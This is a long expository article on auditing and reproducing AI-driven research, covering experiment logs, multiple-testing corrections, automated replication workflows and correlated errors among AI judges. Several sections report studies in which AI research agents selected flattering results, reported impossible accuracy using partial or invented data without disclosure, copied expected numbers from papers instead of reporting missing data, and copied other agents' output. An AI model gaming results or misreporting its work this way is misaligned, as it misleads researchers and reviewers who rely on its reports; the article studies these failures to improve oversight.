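Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs against tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reports that every plate of samples had a bar code, that the system recorded each plate's movements, and that a database stored all the measurements. Eve's tests indicated that TNP-470, a compound investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite, and separate enzyme tests confirmed this. However, the yeast for Eve's tests was prepared outside the machine, so a log of Eve's actions would not cover that step.

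Adam derived its hypotheses from an explicit logical model of yeast metabolism, so its record could include the actual reason for each one. With a language model, the recorded reason for a hypothesis is not guaranteed to be the actual one.

### Why failed attempts belong in the record

Suppose an agent tests twenty wordings of the vaccine reminder at the usual 5% significance level, and none of them has any effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

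If the best of twenty wordings has a p-value of 0.03, a reader who sees only that test will think a result this strong would occur by luck only 3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of twenty tests produces a result this strong by luck is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

A log of all twenty tests lets the reader correct for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. This gives a new threshold of 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false finding just below 5%, and the wording with p = 0.03 no longer passes. If a paper mentions only one test, the reader can't make the correction because they don't know how many tests were run.

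The full count can also strengthen a result. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 of them with p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one confirmation. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting 12 or more by chance would be around 2 in 100 billion. A systematic fault in the experiments could still have produced false confirmations, but luck can't explain most of the 12.

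Failed attempts don't weaken a proof. DeepMind's system tried and failed to solve 344 problems, but that doesn't make its nine Erdős proofs any less valid.

### Do auditors find more faults with the logs?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that AI scientists do select flattering results. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented pattern-recognition task. In machine learning, researchers are supposed to choose a method by its scores on training and validation data and to use a separate test set only once, at the end.

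The team gave each system five candidate studies and recorded which one it chose to report. It then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it in 1% of trials before the change and 10% afterwards.

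In another experiment the team scrambled 20% or 30% of the answers, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. For each of four types of fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

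| What the auditor had | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the paper. The logs and code helped a great deal, but false alarms would still be a problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, an auditor with the logs and code would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

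The experiment probably makes logs look somewhat more useful than they are. The team inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so the logs were certain to contain evidence of those faults. But the auditor was a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better. The result does not show how much logs would help human auditors.

### Claims that drift from their evidence

AI systems often revise a method several times during a project, and their description of it can stop matching the code. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an unresolved mismatch "claim drift". Their system, XCIENTIST, was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. Its first version replaced the model instead and performed worse. If the system had then described this as a test of the corrections,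 readers would have drawn a conclusion about a method it had not tested.

XCIENTIST keeps the source passages behind each idea, tracks every design change and specifies in advance what a test must include. Wang and colleagues audited its work on three tasks by checking whether its claims matched the cited sources, the code and the experiments. Its rate of claim drift ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, compared with 10% to 100% for three other systems.

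These rates include both confirmed mismatches and claims that the auditors could not verify. Adding up the published counts separates the two. The last column includes the results of a second review, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the unverified claims.

| System | Checks of claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
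| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

In the first round, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. After the second review, the rate was about 1% for XCIENTIST and 8% for EvoScientist. Most of the initially unverifiable claims turned out to be supported, but others were mismatches that had gone undetected because records were missing.

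XCIENTIST's own developers ran this audit. Each system was judged on its own claims, which may have differed in difficulty. When people reviewed 20 of the records with access to more evidence, they changed six of the labels. The audit also can't show which of XCIENTIST's features caused the difference.

### What developers release

Most developers do not release enough for outsiders to repeat such an audit. Ding and colleagues examined the public materials for 24 research systems. Twenty (83%) came with code and 17 (71%) with prompts, but only nine (38%) came with random seeds or traces. For eight systems, the materials did not disclose how many attempts were made and how the reported result was chosen, which is information needed to correct for multiple tests.

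The sample is small, and the survey did not test whether the released code runs. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released materials but only 60% of those for selection. The shortage of seeds and traces is therefore better established than the figure for selection.

### What a log can miss

A log covers only the steps that pass through the recorder. A researcher could try 19 reminder wordings in a separate chat, then switch on the recorder for the twentieth. The log's hashes and timestamps would all be correct, but it would mislead readers by leaving out the first 19 attempts. Omissions can also be accidental. Some chatbots carry summaries of earlier conversations into new ones, so the transcript of one chat may lack information that the model used.

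The reasons an AI agent logs for its choices may not be the real ones. Mo points out that people who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, but an agent has no reputation to protect, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. An agent could write that it excluded 130 patients because of incomplete records, even though it would have kept them if the first result had been stronger.

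An auditor can test such an explanation by experiment. Luo and colleagues changed the test scores and watched the systems' choice of candidate change, rather than asking the systems why they preferred one. In the reminder study, an auditor could hide the vaccination results, repeat the exclusion step several times and see whether the agent still removes the same patients. This requires a saved copy of the agent's full input at that step and access to the same model.

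Many logs are too long for anyone to read. Mo notes that agents can run for days or weeks, and proposes automatic checks for everything, human review of random samples and flagged items, and a full review only when the stakes are high. Random samples usually catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. A reviewer who reads 500 of 10,000 steps at random is almost certain to see at least one fault if 1% of the steps are wrong, but has only a 5% chance of seeing it if a single step is wrong.

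Finding the faulty step in a study is harder than suspecting that there is one. Luo and colleagues scored their auditor on yes-or-no verdicts, so its 74% accuracy does not show how often it could identify the right step. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which AI judges scored below 55% and were weakest at verifying evidence. Sometimes no single step looks wrong. In one of the AI Scientist projects that Rasheed and colleagues describe, the plan called for tests with several settings, later code effectively tested only one, and the paper still described them all. To notice this, an auditor would have to compare the plan, the code and the paper, which are far apart in the log.

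Privacy and commercial secrecy limit what teams can share. A full log of the reminder study would contain patients' medical records, and a company's logs may reveal its methods. The company could publish only the hashes and show the log to an auditor in confidence. Readers would know that nobody had edited the log since the company published the hashes, but they would have to trust the auditor about its contents.

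### Can anyone refute a result if the model has changed?

Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that current claims about AI reasoning fail Karl Popper's test that a scientific statement must be refutable. Companies keep updating their models, so the original team may be unable to repeat a discovery even with a complete transcript. Most teams do not publish the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much of the idea came from the people writing the prompts. Unreported failures also make the model look better than it is.

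Mossel mainly worries that the model may have retrieved the result from its training data, possibly from a source that worded it differently or was in another language. Some of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro "solved" in January 2026 already had solutions in the literature, which gives this worry some support. Mossel therefore asks for the training code, the training data, the model and the full transcript.

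One reply is that the objection applies to claims about how a result arose, not to the result itself. Mo relies on a similar distinction between discovery and justification. The chemist August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and other chemists could test the structure without repeating the dream. Similarly, a Lean proof remains valid after the model that found it is no longer available, and anyone can test the reminders on new patients.

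This reply is weaker when the model is part of the measurement. Suppose an agent sorted 2,000 patients' written reasons for missing appointments into categories. A later model might sort them differently, and nobody could repeat the original step. Stored prompts and answers would at least let people check the categories by hand.

Symposium offers a second reply by keeping permanent entries, so later readers can inspect what an agent published even if the model no longer exists. This meets part of Mossel's request. But the record belongs to a laboratory, project or company, which need not make it public, and it contains only what the agents chose to publish. Mo also recommends archiving models where possible and repeating runs to show how much the results vary.

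None of this shows whether a model's idea was original. Checking that would require a searchable copy of the model's training data. IBM has released the data for its Granite models, but Mossel notes that none of the major commercial models come with theirs.

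## Re-running published analyses and screening papers for errors

Most published studies have no step-by-step log. The nearest equivalent is the *replication package*, which contains the data, code and instructions that many journals now require authors to deposit. Running a package shows whether it produces the numbers in the paper, but the work is slow and tedious. In the randomized trial in which AI-led teams did worst, Brodeur and colleagues cite estimates that this work costs about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor. AI agents can now do much of it, and some can also look for mistakes in the paper itself.

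### From a paper to a verdict

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, describe an automated workflow for political science papers. It has five main steps:

1. It fetches the materials. The system reads the paper's PDF, finds the link to the replication package and downloads it from a public archive.
2. It rebuilds the software environment. Authors usually write code for their own computers, so the system corrects file locations, installs missing add-ons and replaces commands that current software no longer accepts.
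3. It runs all the authors' scripts and logs every regression they produce, including the coefficients (the estimated effects), standard errors and sample sizes.
4. It matches the output to the printed tables. A model that can read images extracts the coefficients from the PDF. The system rounds each computed coefficient to the same number of decimal places as the printed one and requires the two to be equal. If the vaccine reminder paper printed an effect of 0.060, a computed 0.0597 would match and 0.0612 would not.
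5. It classifies the paper. A paper is fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matches, largely reproducible if more than 80% do, and partially reproducible if 50–80% do. Papers below 80% get up to three rounds of repairs before the final verdict.

Claude coordinates these steps and interprets error messages, but ordinary programs do all the statistical calculations. The same version of the workflow therefore gives the same numbers each time. When a new kind of failure occurs, Claude proposes a fix, which a person reviews before it becomes a permanent rule.

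Xu and Yang demonstrate the workflow on a 2017 study of polling stations and vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran the study's 25 scripts and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in the regression tables. The other four depended on a survey file that the author could not share publicly. The process, including some further statistical tests, took less than four minutes and needed no human help.

### Where reproductions break down

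Xu and Yang then applied the workflow to 384 papers that three leading political science journals published between 2010 and 2025.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No replication package | 109 |
| Restricted data | 24 |
| Usable package, but some coefficients did not match | 14 |
| Fully reproduced | 237 |

Missing materials caused 133 of the 147 failures. Of the 251 papers with usable packages, 94.4% were fully reproducible. After weighting the sample to represent all the journals' quantitative papers, Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% were fully reproducible before the journals adopted transparency rules and 79.8% afterwards. The three journals adopted their rules at different times, and reproducibility rose at about the time each one did, so the rules were probably responsible.

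Most of the 14 remaining failures also came from incomplete packages, such as ones with a missing or corrupted data file. Xu and Yang attributed four to the workflow's own limits, mostly difficulty connecting the code's output to the printed tables. They reported only one case in which the code ran but gave different numbers from the paper.

The workflow could often repair broken code. In ten packages it got past problems such as missing add-ons, outdated commands and a misnamed column. But in a separate test on 67 older studies, it failed on 12 because their archives had gone offline since an earlier team downloaded them. With that team's saved copies, it reproduced all 67.

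The 94.4% figure comes from a fairly narrow test. The workflow compares only coefficients in the main regression tables, so a wrong standard error, graph or appendix table would not count against a paper. It also checks each printed coefficient against all the coefficients the code produced, so a match can be a coincidence. If a table prints 0.02 and the code produced 500 coefficients, several might round to 0.02. The workflow reduces this risk by matching whole tables to the commands that generated them and using each computed value only once.

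Agents have also reproduced work outside the social sciences. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) covers case studies in computer networking, physics simulation and genomics. It estimates that the agent cut researchers' effort by a factor of four to six, at an API cost of about $34. The physics simulation had originally run on graphics processors that the team could not match, but its conclusions about how performance scales held on ordinary ones. In the genomics study, the agent could reproduce the stages run by formal workflow software, but an expert had to explain how the pieces fitted together in the stages that relied on loose scripts. The team concluded that better-organized files would have helped more than a better model.

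### People, chatbots and coding agents

The only randomized comparison of AI with people is the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, which used much older AI. The main models available were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. At seven events between February and November 2024, the organizers assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

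Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published article, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organizers had already reproduced the results with minor adjustments, so the task was possible.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
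| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Access to ChatGPT made no clear difference to whether or how quickly a team reproduced the results, but AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The trial can't show why, but people may have checked the code less closely when they had help. AI-led teams did poorly partly because the ChatGPT used in the trial could run Python but not Stata or R, the languages of the original studies.

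Coding agents, which can install software, run programs and fix their own mistakes, are much better suited to the task. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. A typical task was to run the code and report a particular coefficient. The team had first run the materials by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. It also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The team removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, and averaged the agents' results over three runs.

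Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, gave the right answer on 93.4% of tasks and got every task right for 78.0% of papers. The figures for Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Many packages were missing add-ons or had file paths that worked only on the authors' computers. Claude Code overcame these problems every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks.

Claude Code's scores are far above the 37% from the 2024 trial, though the tasks were different. The test also measures how often an agent wrongly casts doubt on a sound paper. All but ten of the tasks had a known, reproducible answer, so an agent that reported a different number was wrong. If a journal had relied on a single run of Claude Code and treated every wrong answer as a discrepancy, it would have wrongly queried about 22 of every 100 papers. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a person still has to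 check a reported mismatch before anyone blames the authors.

### How serious are 3,460 discrepancies?

The largest project so far is in economics. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied its workflow to 4,452 replication packages from five top journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

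The errors are probably much less serious than this figure suggests. It counts every article with a flagged discrepancy, whether that is a misprint in an appendix or a main result that fails to reproduce. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 300 numbers, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of not matching the code's output. The chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The figure could therefore arise even if 199 of every 200 published numbers were right, but it could also arise if many articles had serious problems.

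Some of the flags may be the workflow's mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues try to reproduce each article partly to test whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. They were still improving the workflow when they released the results in September 2026, and had completed a smaller share of the computing for appendices than for articles.

The 78% is therefore compatible with Xu and Yang's finding that 94.4% of usable packages reproduced fully. They studied a different field and checked only the coefficients in the main regression tables, whereas Schwartz and colleagues also counted discrepancies in appendices. Most of the errors that people found when reproducing psychology articles were also minor, although about 63% of the articles had at least one error. To estimate how many economics articles reach a wrong conclusion, somebody would have to sort the flags by whether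 they affect a main claim.

The project shows that reproduction at this scale is feasible. Future reproductions may also need less computing time, since in 496 articles the workflow found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy.

### Rewriting the analysis without the code

Running the authors' code again can't show whether the paper describes it correctly. A stricter test is to write new code from the paper's description. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents do this for 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication had already reproduced.

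One AI model read each paper and wrote out its methods without any results. Another copied the layout of the results tables with every number blanked out. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a program to fill in each table. It was not allowed to see the paper or the authors' code. The team searched the agent's logs for use of forbidden files and checked its programs for numbers it had typed in rather than calculated.

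The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, matched the direction of the original effect for 91% of the coefficients it produced. The worst matched 75%, not far above the 68% an agent would get by always guessing a positive effect. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original, roughly the margin researchers allow for chance. These figures exclude the coefficients that agents failed to produce, about one in five on average.

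Whole papers were harder to reproduce. Kohler and colleagues graded each number by how far it was from the original and averaged the grades. Even the most successful agents earned an A on only about a fifth of papers, which required numbers within about 2% of the original.

When the new code gave a different result, an AI model compared it with the authors' code to find the cause. It most often attributed the difference to the paper leaving out a detail or describing the code incorrectly. For example, one paper left out the numeric codes its dataset used for political parties. One agent guessed that 100 meant the Democrats, and another correctly guessed 200. The next most common explanation was a mistake by the agents. People audited 49 of the explanations, confirming 33 and remaining unsure about another ten, so they are only a rough guide.

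One failed attempt to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it, because agents do not always make the same choices. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers, results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs. The overall grades for tables were much more stable. Ten runs that agree with each other and disagree with the paper are a better reason to look for a mistake, although the agents may have misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way every time.

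### Agents that know the expected answer

Kohler and colleagues hid the results because, in early versions of their system, agents that could see the published numbers often copied them. A copied number always matches, so the agent appears to have reproduced the study.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured this using their ten impossible tasks, for which the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the materials supplied. In the first of three set-ups, the agents had only the data and code. In the second, they also had the published paper. The third added a prompt that encouraged them to confirm the paper's results by exploring "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choosing the results closest to those in the paper.

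With three runs of ten tasks, each agent had 30 chances to recognize that a task was impossible. The percentages that the team reports correspond to these counts:

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Data, code and paper | 19 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Data, code, paper and confirming prompt | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Seeing the paper alone misled Claude Code in more than a third of its attempts. It tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. Codex mostly avoided this mistake until it also received the confirming prompt.

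Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's fall from 100% to 70% to the prompt, but the runs with the prompt also included the paper. Claude Code did slightly better in those runs than when it had the paper but not the prompt. The evidence that the prompt itself causes harm therefore comes from Codex, and ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

On the full set of tasks, Codex's score rose from 62.1% with data and code to 65.4% when it also had the paper, and to 74.1% when the confirming prompt was added. Part of this gain is probably real, because a paper can explain which file to run, and an agent under pressure to get a result may keep trying after an error. But when a task is possible, a copied answer looks the same as a calculated one, so the score can't show how much of the gain came from copying.

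The prompt is dangerous because it resembles ordinary instructions. An editor might ask an agent to "verify that these results reproduce", and a supervisor might want a reproduction to agree with the published table. Suppose the vaccine reminder code gives an effect of four percentage points and the paper reports six. A sycophantic agent could drop some patients, add a control for age and try a few other changes until it gets six, then present the final version as a successful reproduction. These changes can each look reasonable on their own.

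Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on an older set of 54 social science tasks when they could see the papers' titles and authors. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed these details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have used the titles and authors to recall or infer some answers.

The simplest protection is to hide the published results from the agent and have a separate program compare its output with them, as Kohler and colleagues did. The agent loses some helpful context, so it will fail more often on messy packages. A journal could also occasionally remove an essential data file to test whether the agent reports it missing.

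A related problem affects agents that choose their own analysis. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses language models to reanalyse published claims and compares the results with reanalyses by people. It cautions that a model may agree with the original more often than people do because it follows the paper's description more closely, rather than because it is more accurate. High agreement therefore supports the original result only if the analyst could have reached a different one.

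### What a matching number leaves open

Suppose the script for the reminder study treats a blank vaccination field as "vaccinated", and blanks are more common among patients who got a reminder. The script will overestimate the reminder's effect, and every reproduction will repeat the error.

In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, two of the studies at each event contained coding errors known to the organizers, although their selected results could be reproduced. Nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced those results, but the average team in the trial missed about 85% of the known errors, and AI-led teams missed more than the others. A journal that checked only whether the numbers matched would have approved these studies despite their faulty code.

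New code written from the paper's description can catch some of these mistakes. An agent that read "we compared the share of patients vaccinated" would probably not count blanks as vaccinations, so its result would differ from the published one. But if the agent also counted the blanks, as the authors did, it would appear to confirm the result.

A correct calculation can also depend heavily on a few data points. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This is less alarming than it sounds, since an article may report hundreds of estimates, and one close to zero can double after a tiny absolute change. Still, a reader could not learn about this sensitivity from a successful reproduction, and the workflow can measure it once the code is running.

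Xu and Yang used their reproduced studies in a similar way. They looked at 92 studies that used *instrumental variables*, a method for estimating the effect of a cause from the part of its variation that comes from an outside source. In the Colombian study, the cause was polling station size and the outside source was the legal limit on it. The method works only if the outside source affects the outcome through that cause alone, which usually can't be tested directly.

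The workflow ran 215 analyses from these studies. The median instrumental-variable estimate was three times as large as the estimate from an ordinary regression. In studies without an experiment, the gap was wider where the outside source had less influence on the cause. One would expect this pattern if the method's main assumption often failed. Although the workflow reproduced the estimates, Xu and Yang conclude that many of them rest on fragile assumptions. An earlier project on 67 of these studies took about four years of manual work, while the workflow processed the larger set in days.

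### Reading papers for mistakes

Some errors are visible without any data or code. In *Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors*, Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues present DORIS, a program that extracts numbers such as coefficients and standard errors from economics tables and looks for reporting errors. Numbers in a table often constrain each other. Suppose the reminder paper prints an effect of 0.060 with a standard error of 0.22 and marks it as statistically significant. The effect is only about a quarter of its standard error, far too small to be significant, so at least one of the three entries must be wrong. The true standard error may be 0.022, misprinted with a zero missing. A program can find the contradiction, but somebody needs the original output to know which entry to correct.

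Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to find objective mistakes in the formulas, derivations, calculations, figures and tables of papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. They excluded matters of opinion, such as whether a paper was important. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. Most of the mistakes were fairly minor.

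If the same false-alarm rate applied throughout, about 3.9 of the 4.7 reported mistakes per paper would be real. A journal that screened 1,000 papers would receive about 4,700 reports, about 800 of them wrong. That is manageable if each report points to a specific equation or table, because an author can usually confirm or reject it quickly. The false-alarm rate does not measure how many mistakes the checker missed, so a paper with no reports may still contain mistakes.

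In the 2024 trial, Brodeur and colleagues found that the AI-led teams caught far fewer real errors than the other teams, but found no evidence that these teams reported more false ones. The major errors included wrongly defined variables and incorrectly combined datasets. To notice such a mistake, a checker has to compare what the code does with what the study is supposed to measure, and may also need to understand the data.

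After finding a mistake, an agent still has to judge how much it matters. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes REPRO-Bench, a test in which an agent examines a social science paper and rates how well its major findings reproduce on a scale from 1 to 4. The best score that Alizadeh and colleagues cite is 36.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing if all four ratings are equally common. That score comes from an older agent, so it is a poor guide to current ones. It does suggest that an agent that can run a paper's code may not be able to judge what a discrepancy means for the paper's conclusion.

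## Repeating studies cheaply, and when repetition adds evidence

Checking whether luck produced a study's result takes a new test of the claim, not just a rerun of the code. AI agents can now attempt such a test within an hour for some studies. A successful repeat should raise confidence less if it could contain the same mistakes as the original.

### What one success is worth

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis showed how to estimate the chance that a positive result is true. The estimate depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the chance that a study detects a real effect (its *power*), and the chance that it reports an effect when there is none.

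Suppose researchers test 1,000 ways of getting more patients vaccinated, and 10% of them work. With 80% power, the studies detect 80 of the 100 that work. With a 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 that don't work also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens added replication to this calculation in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (2007). Suppose another team repeats all 125 successful studies with new patients and the same power. On average, it will confirm 80 × 0.8 = 64 of the true findings and 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 of the false ones. Of the claims that pass both tests, 64 out of 66.25, or 97%, are true.

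The same result follows from the odds. Each independent success multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16. The odds rise from 1 to 9 before any study to 16 to 9 after the first success and 256 to 9 after the second. A failure in the second study is weaker evidence than a success. It lowers the chance that the claim is true from 64% to 27%, because 16 true findings will fail the second test along with about 43 false ones.

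The 97% figure assumes that luck caused every false positive. Suppose instead that half of them came from a flaw that the second team copies, such as a script that counts blank vaccination fields as "vaccinated". Those 22.5 false findings will replicate every time, and about 1.1 of the other 22.5 will replicate by luck.

| Evidence for the claim | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
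| One positive study | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| A second, fully independent success | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| A second success, when half the false positives come from a copied flaw | 64 | 23.6 | 73% |

More repeats with the same faulty script would add little, and a single repeat with a correct script would be more useful than any number of them. Even if those repeats with the faulty script were large enough to confirm all 80 true findings and rule out every finding due to chance, the 22.5 flawed findings would still pass, and the share of true claims would stop at 80 ÷ 102.5, or 78%.

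### Counting checks that share errors

Statisticians can express this loss as an *effective number* of independent checks. Suppose *n* checks each produce an estimate with error variance σ², and the errors of any two checks have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Averaging *m* independent checks would give a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

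With a correlation of 0.2, 100 checks count as 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8, independent checks. A thousand would count as 4.98, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

Copies of one AI model are likely to have correlated errors because they have the same training. Their answers vary somewhat from run to run, but if the model has learned a statistical method incorrectly, most copies will misapply it. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, so they can pick up the same errors.

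The correlation has to be between the checkers' errors, not their answers, since two accurate checkers will usually agree because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the formula to repeated judgments by a single model, therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

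This affects AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

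Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because some of these items are ambiguous and Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people chose. But the nine models counted as only 2.0 votes on another test that had definite answers. Panels of ten people counted as roughly four to six votes on the sentence tasks, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

A larger panel of 32 models did no better on similar tasks. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that it counted as 2.0 to 2.2 votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

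All these tests used short questions, and most of the models are now old, so the correlation between two whole replications could be higher or lower. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the more accurate models in Kim's data shared more of their errors, so there is little reason to assume that the remaining mistakes will be independent.

### Making checks less alike

Using models from different developers helps, but their errors are still correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 AI judges that checked product labels for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In Kohli's test, the gap between same-family and cross-family correlations was much smaller, and the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each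 combined models from different companies.

A better approach is to measure which models make the same mistakes and choose the panel accordingly. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models that ranked 15th or lower in accuracy but made different mistakes. The panels' diversity score rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly too. Measuring shared mistakes requires known answers, which are easier to get for short questions than for original research.

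Majority voting can also discard correct answers that only a few members of a panel give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If 14 agents confirm a study and one objects, someone should read the objection before accepting the majority's conclusion.

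Repeating a study with a different method can remove a shared error that would remain if only the model changed. If a clinic's database has blank fields, every model may count the blanks the same way. Comparing the result with the number of vaccine doses used would avoid this problem, because the dose count doesn't depend on those fields. Kohler and colleagues had agents write new code from a paper's description. This is a weaker change of method, because the new code still uses the old data.

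Checkers should also work without seeing the original result or each other's answers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked each to test six hypotheses. The agents worked alone, revised their reports after written reviews by other AI systems, then revised them again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The reviews hardly changed how widely the estimates varied, but seeing the top reports made the estimates much more alike, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. Anyone who saw only the final reports could mistake this imitation for 150 analysts independently reaching the same conclusion.

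The agents had to work in isolated environments. In trial runs without isolation, some found and copied other agents' output.

### Repeating machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning studies are the easiest for an agent to repeat, because the experiments are computer programs. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks made from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has one hour on one-seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment, usually at a smaller scale than the original, and draw the figure.

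They also trained Faraday, a fairly small model that plans the experiment and directs GPT-5.5 to write the code. An AI judge scored it above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which Faraday had trained on, and on 60% of science tasks that were new to it.

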